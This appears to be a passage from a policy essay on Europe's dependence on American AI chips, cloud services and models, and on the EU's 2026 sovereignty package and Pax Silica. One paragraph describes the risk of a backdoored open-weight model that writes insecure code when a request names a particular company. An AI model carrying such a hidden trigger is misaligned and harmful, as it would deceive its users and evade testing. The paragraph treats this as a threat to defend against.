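**Cloud services.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud market, while European companies' share has fallen from nearly 30% in 2017 to about half that, according to CER's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* European providers can already store files and run ordinary software. They are weaker in the hundreds of more specialised services that the American companies offer, and customers who have built on those services have to rewrite their software to leave. A ministry might manage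 this in one to three years, but moving a whole economy would take far longer.

**Models.** Mistral, Europe's one significant model developer, trains mostly on American hardware. Gerut (2026), in *'Getting control where we can'*, describes chips as the one critical component of "sovereign AI" that has to come from outside. Training frontier models is also getting more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research from 2024 in which the cost was growing by a factor of two to three and a half a year. Even the lower rate would multiply it by 32 in five years. Growth may have slowed since, but nobody could budget for training as confidently as governments budgeted for Galileo at the start.

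The times and some of the costs below are rough estimates from comparable projects.

| Layer | Europe's position | Substitute | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Monopoly on EUV, with an American light source | Light source made in Europe | A few billion euros | 5 years or more |
| Chip manufacture | About 10.5% of world output, almost nothing at the leading edge | New factory, probably with a foreign operator | About €30 billion | Around 2032 |
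| AI chips | Under 1% of revenue among companies that only design chips | European start-ups | Tens of billions | 10 years or more |
| Data centres | About 12 gigawatts | European operators | €300 billion to triple capacity | Mid-2030s |
| Cloud services | About 15% of the European market | European providers | Unknown | 1–3 years for one ministry |
| Models | One significant developer | Models whose files anyone can download | Under €1 million per copy in use | Months |

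### Money announced and money committed

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, plus strategies on open-source software and on AI in the energy sector. In July the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI models.

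| Programme | Announced | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion from the EU, plus at least as much from member states |
| Second Chips Act | €120 billion by 2035 | Nothing |
| Tripling of data centre capacity | €300 billion by 2036 | A target, mostly for private investors |
| ASML's stake in Mistral | €1.3 billion | €1.3 billion |
| EU–Canada partnership | No known amount | Nothing known |

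The gigafactory figure consists of €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that the Commission hopes private investors will add. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that little of the public share is firm. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not agreed.

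The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a centre is running, but they will not pay for its construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the centre's computing equipment. For a centre with €4 billion of equipment, the EU would buy at most €680 million of time, and member states would have to buy at least as much as the EU. Investors must finance the building first and find other customers for most of the capacity.

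The gigafactories' anchor customers may well be American, because the tender documents allow global cloud companies to fill that role. The services these companies run there need not meet the gigafactory's own sovereignty conditions. This is a sensible way to find enough customers, but it does little to reduce dependence on American cloud companies such as Amazon. The chips will be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the centres, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

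The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped. Bids were due on 12 November, but the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, now gives a deadline of 4 February 2027 for one part of the call, so that member states have time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. Bidding for the other part closed on 3 December. The winners should start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first centres are unlikely to open before late 2028. Private investors are meant to supply two thirds of the money, the same share that companies were supposed to pay for deploying Galileo before they pulled out.

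The second Chips Act has no budget yet, because the Commission presented it while the EU was negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034. Chastanet warned that money would be scarcer than for the first act. Frank Bösenberg, who runs an association of chip companies in Saxony, told Science|Business that the proposal was for now "more a wish list than a real industrial policy". DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry lobby, wants at least €20 billion from the next EU budget. French officials support the act in general but want proof that European customers would buy from the proposed leading-edge factory.

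The Cloud and AI Development Act would spend less and regulate more. It would sort government cloud contracts into four levels of sensitivity. American companies could serve the first level, and probably the second through joint ventures majority-owned by a European company. They could serve the third only if the Commission made an exception for the United States. The fourth would require full European control, but only about 1% of public-sector data would fall under it, according to Blancato.

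The Commission estimates, according to CER, that the act would exclude non-European providers from between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts. Member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with American cloud companies, so the excluded part might be worth between €108 million and €1.1 billion. The European cloud market is on course to reach €200 billion by 2028. When the Commission itself bought "sovereign" cloud services for €180 million, it found that no European firm could offer hardware free of foreign-controlled components. The act relaxes that hardware requirement. But European providers that want the most sensitive contracts would have to ensure that no foreign company or government controls the development of any of their software, which would take a great deal of work today.

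ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral is small by comparison, but ASML has actually made it. It gives Mistral a long-term European shareholder, though the money also goes mostly towards American chips. The EU and Canada were still preparing their partnership in October. According to Reiners, they want bargaining power and a chance to explore alternatives to American AI. Canada has good AI researchers and the model developer Cohere, but it makes no advanced chips either.

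The EU has already funded some useful computing infrastructure. According to slides from EuroHPC JU, investment in 19 smaller "AI factories", attached to public supercomputers, totals €2.6 billion. JUPITER in Germany is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. Researchers and start-ups can use these facilities, but they were never meant to handle computing for Europe's hospitals and banks.

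### Chinese open-weight models as a backup

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so no government can switch it off. American companies such as Meta pioneered these models, but Chinese companies now lead. Reiners says the best Chinese ones perform comparably to American models and are much cheaper to run.

The gap is modest, at four to seven months by AISI's estimate. A lag of that length would hardly affect a ministry that summarises documents, but it would matter to a team that searches hospital software for flaws, because an attacker might have a better model. Even Kimi K3 clearly trailed the best American models in the July hacking tests.

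Running a model like Kimi K3 takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which holds the model but leaves little memory for running it. Two servers, or 16 accelerators, would have ample memory. The Commission expects a gigafactory with 75,000 to 100,000 accelerators to cost at least €4–5 billion, or about €50,000 per accelerator, including the building and power supply. At that rate, the 16 accelerators for one working copy of the model would cost about €800,000.

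A Chinese model that runs on a European ministry's own servers sends nothing to China, unless the ministry connects it to something that does. The more serious risk is that its developer deliberately trained a fault into it. The model could, for instance, write insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company, and ordinary tests would probably miss this. Chinese models also tend to follow Beijing's position on subjects such as Taiwan. A government can reduce these risks, but not remove them, by using other tools to check the code the model writes and by keeping the model away from sensitive decisions.

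Europe would also depend on Chinese developers for new versions of their models. China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and could restrict model weights too, or companies could stop publishing them. The damage would come slowly, because the old versions would keep working, whereas American models stopped within hours in June 2026. An article from IMD, a Swiss business school, argues that replacing one foreign supplier with another only changes which country a buyer depends on. The article makes this argument in defence of Chinese equipment makers, but it also applies to Chinese models.

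The choice is also politically awkward. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. The EU now treats China as a systemic rival, and France and Germany are pushing for a tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods. Washington could also penalise Europeans who use Chinese models. Governments might therefore do better to keep several models in reserve, including open ones from Mistral and American companies. Washington cannot take back an American open-weight model that a European agency has already downloaded.

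### What the EU got from Pax Silica

On 3 June, the day the Commission unveiled its sovereignty package, the member states' ambassadors approved EU membership of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains. The State Department launched it on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Israel. The pact covers everything from minerals and chip factories to data centres, and aims to keep China from dominating them. *‘Pax Silica’ and Pursuit of Greenland* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the pact's declaration as a statement of shared principles with no means of enforcement. The United States offers technology and access to its market, and its partners supply minerals, factories and capital.

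The EU had practical reasons to join. It wanted advanced American chips and less reliance on China for minerals. It also risked being divided, since Finland and Sweden had signed on their own, and the Commission argued that member states should join as a bloc. France objected most strongly. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France portrayed the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe and a contradiction of the sovereignty agenda.

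France's concerns shaped the terms, which Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* sets out. The declaration does not legally bind the EU, and membership does not change European export controls, investment screening or regulation. The Commission must consult the Council before meetings and protect European unity. France also obtained informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Neither the terms nor the assurances would stop Congress from passing the MATCH Act.

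The EU got much less on access. The Commission joined the pact believing that its August 2025 trade statement with Washington already guaranteed Europe advanced chips, and said it would ask the United States to confirm this. But in that statement the United States promised only to try to ease exports once the EU had adopted security requirements like its own. Viola, who signed the pact for the Commission, did not get even an informal assurance of access. The signing took place on 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*, and Anthropic's two strongest models were switched off at the time.

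Joining was still reasonable, since the EU gave up almost nothing. But the EU had more bargaining power before it signed, when Washington wanted its signature on the declaration, than it has had since. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) notes that Germany and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, joined individually in the same month. Neither is known to have received a promise of access.

### The American case against sovereignty

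US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, thinks most countries should not build their own AI systems at all. His *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* attacks United Nations plans to give every country its own computers, data and models. It never mentions Europe, but its argument also applies to the Commission's package. Helberg argues that forty governments would each subsidise a national champion to copy what already exists, in markets too small to support one, and that American companies would have moved on by the time the copies worked. He thinks countries should instead specialise in what they do best and trade with partners they trust.

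Helberg's example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no company that could build the radio equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run on top. This is a good argument about efficiency but less reassuring to Europeans, because the governments of Sweden and Finland, home to Ericsson and Nokia, have never threatened to cut off American phone networks. The United States also refused to buy the cheapest equipment, from China's Huawei, because it did not trust the supplier. Europeans who worry about American cloud services apply the same reasoning to a friendlier country. Reiners similarly complains that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty.

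ICLE, an American law and economics centre, warns that the Cloud and AI Development Act could deprive Europe of the best AI in the sensitive areas where quality matters most, such as defence. ITIF's *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) summarises Matthew Kilcoyne's argument that mutual dependence protects Europe better than isolation would. Some Europeans partly agree. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) found most member-state governments on the side that noted the lack of local alternatives. CER points out that if European businesses have to buy worse technology, they become less competitive every year, even if Washington never cuts anything off.

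### ASML as leverage

The argument from mutual dependence works only if a break would also hurt Washington. CER thinks Europe's dependence is too one-sided for that, and that Europe should become indispensable in more parts of the supply chain. ASML is Europe's best existing example of an indispensable supplier. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips and needs ASML to maintain those machines, so a long stoppage by ASML would eventually halt the expansion of American AI.

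Such a threat is believable only when carrying it out would hurt Europe less than the coercion it is meant to stop. Suppose that stopping ASML's work for American companies and their suppliers would do Europe 10 units of harm, through lost sales, chip shortages and retaliation. If Washington switched off two AI models for eighteen days, doing 0.6 units of harm, nobody would expect Europe to carry out the threat. If Washington cut off chips, cloud services and models together for a year, doing 50 units of harm, it would have to take the threat seriously. ASML therefore gives Europe some protection against the worst kind of coercion but very little against the milder kind it has actually faced.

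The leverage also belongs more to the Netherlands than to the EU, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. If it restricted them, it would bear most of the risk on behalf of 26 other countries. Washington has leverage too, because the light sources for ASML's EUV machines are made in San Diego. If both sides used their leverage, production of EUV machines would stop.

### Full autonomy or partial insurance

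Full autonomy would be expensive, but not impossibly so. The €120 billion for chips and €300 billion for data centres total €420 billion over about ten years, or roughly 0.2% of the EU's output each year. Private investors would supply most of the money and expect to earn it back. But even if all of it arrived, Europe would have one leading-edge factory, run by a foreign company, and data centres full of American accelerators. Any autonomy would also begin only in the 2030s, too late to help with a cutoff in 2027.

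If Europe insures itself against losing only some American AI technology, it should start with the models and cloud services behind hospitals, power grids, payments and government records, because losing those would hurt soonest. A closed AI model would stop working as soon as Washington ordered it. A cloud service might last longer. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports recent statements that services would run for at least six months after a cutoff, and a suggestion that American companies could sell this period to customers as a guarantee. Accelerators that European companies already own would keep working for years, so an embargo on new ones would take longer to do harm.

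Woodward and Rogoyski propose a strategy of this kind. Europe would negotiate promises of access, but it would also run models on computers it controls, keep open-weight models as a backup, share capacity between countries and train its own specialists. It would not compete to train the strongest model. They also recommend basic security work, such as prompt software updates, which helps no matter who controls the models.

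The €2 billion that the EU and member states are committing to gigafactories would buy about 40,000 accelerators at €50,000 each, enough to run 2,500 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If each copy could handle 100 requests at once, essential services could make 250,000 simultaneous requests, but consumers and most businesses would have to wait. The accelerators would be American, but Europe would have them before a crisis began.

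Under the break-even rule for hedging, such a reserve could be worth buying even without a high risk of a cutoff. Suppose a year without American models would cost essential services €10 billion, and the reserve would last five years and prevent half of that loss. It would be worth buying if the yearly chance of a full-year cutoff were above 8%, or above 32% if the cutoff would last only three months. These losses are invented, and the real ones depend on how quickly hospitals and ministries come to rely on AI. Until a cutoff, universities and start-ups could use the accelerators, which would reduce the reserve's net cost.

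The EU's current plans fit this strategy only partly. The gigafactories will have enough computing power, but investors need paying customers, and the published terms don't require the centres to keep capacity free for an emergency. The cloud rules would protect the most sensitive 1% of public data but leave many hospitals on American services. The EU could improve both fairly cheaply by reserving the right to take over some gigafactory capacity in a crisis and requiring essential services to rehearse a switch to a backup model once a year.

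President Trump will have left office before many of the package's provisions are due to apply, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The spending would look unnecessary under a friendlier successor, and finance ministers would be tempted to let the reserve run down, as Europe did with its rockets. Replacing €2 billion of accelerators every five years would cost €400 million a year, or a little under €1 per person in the EU.
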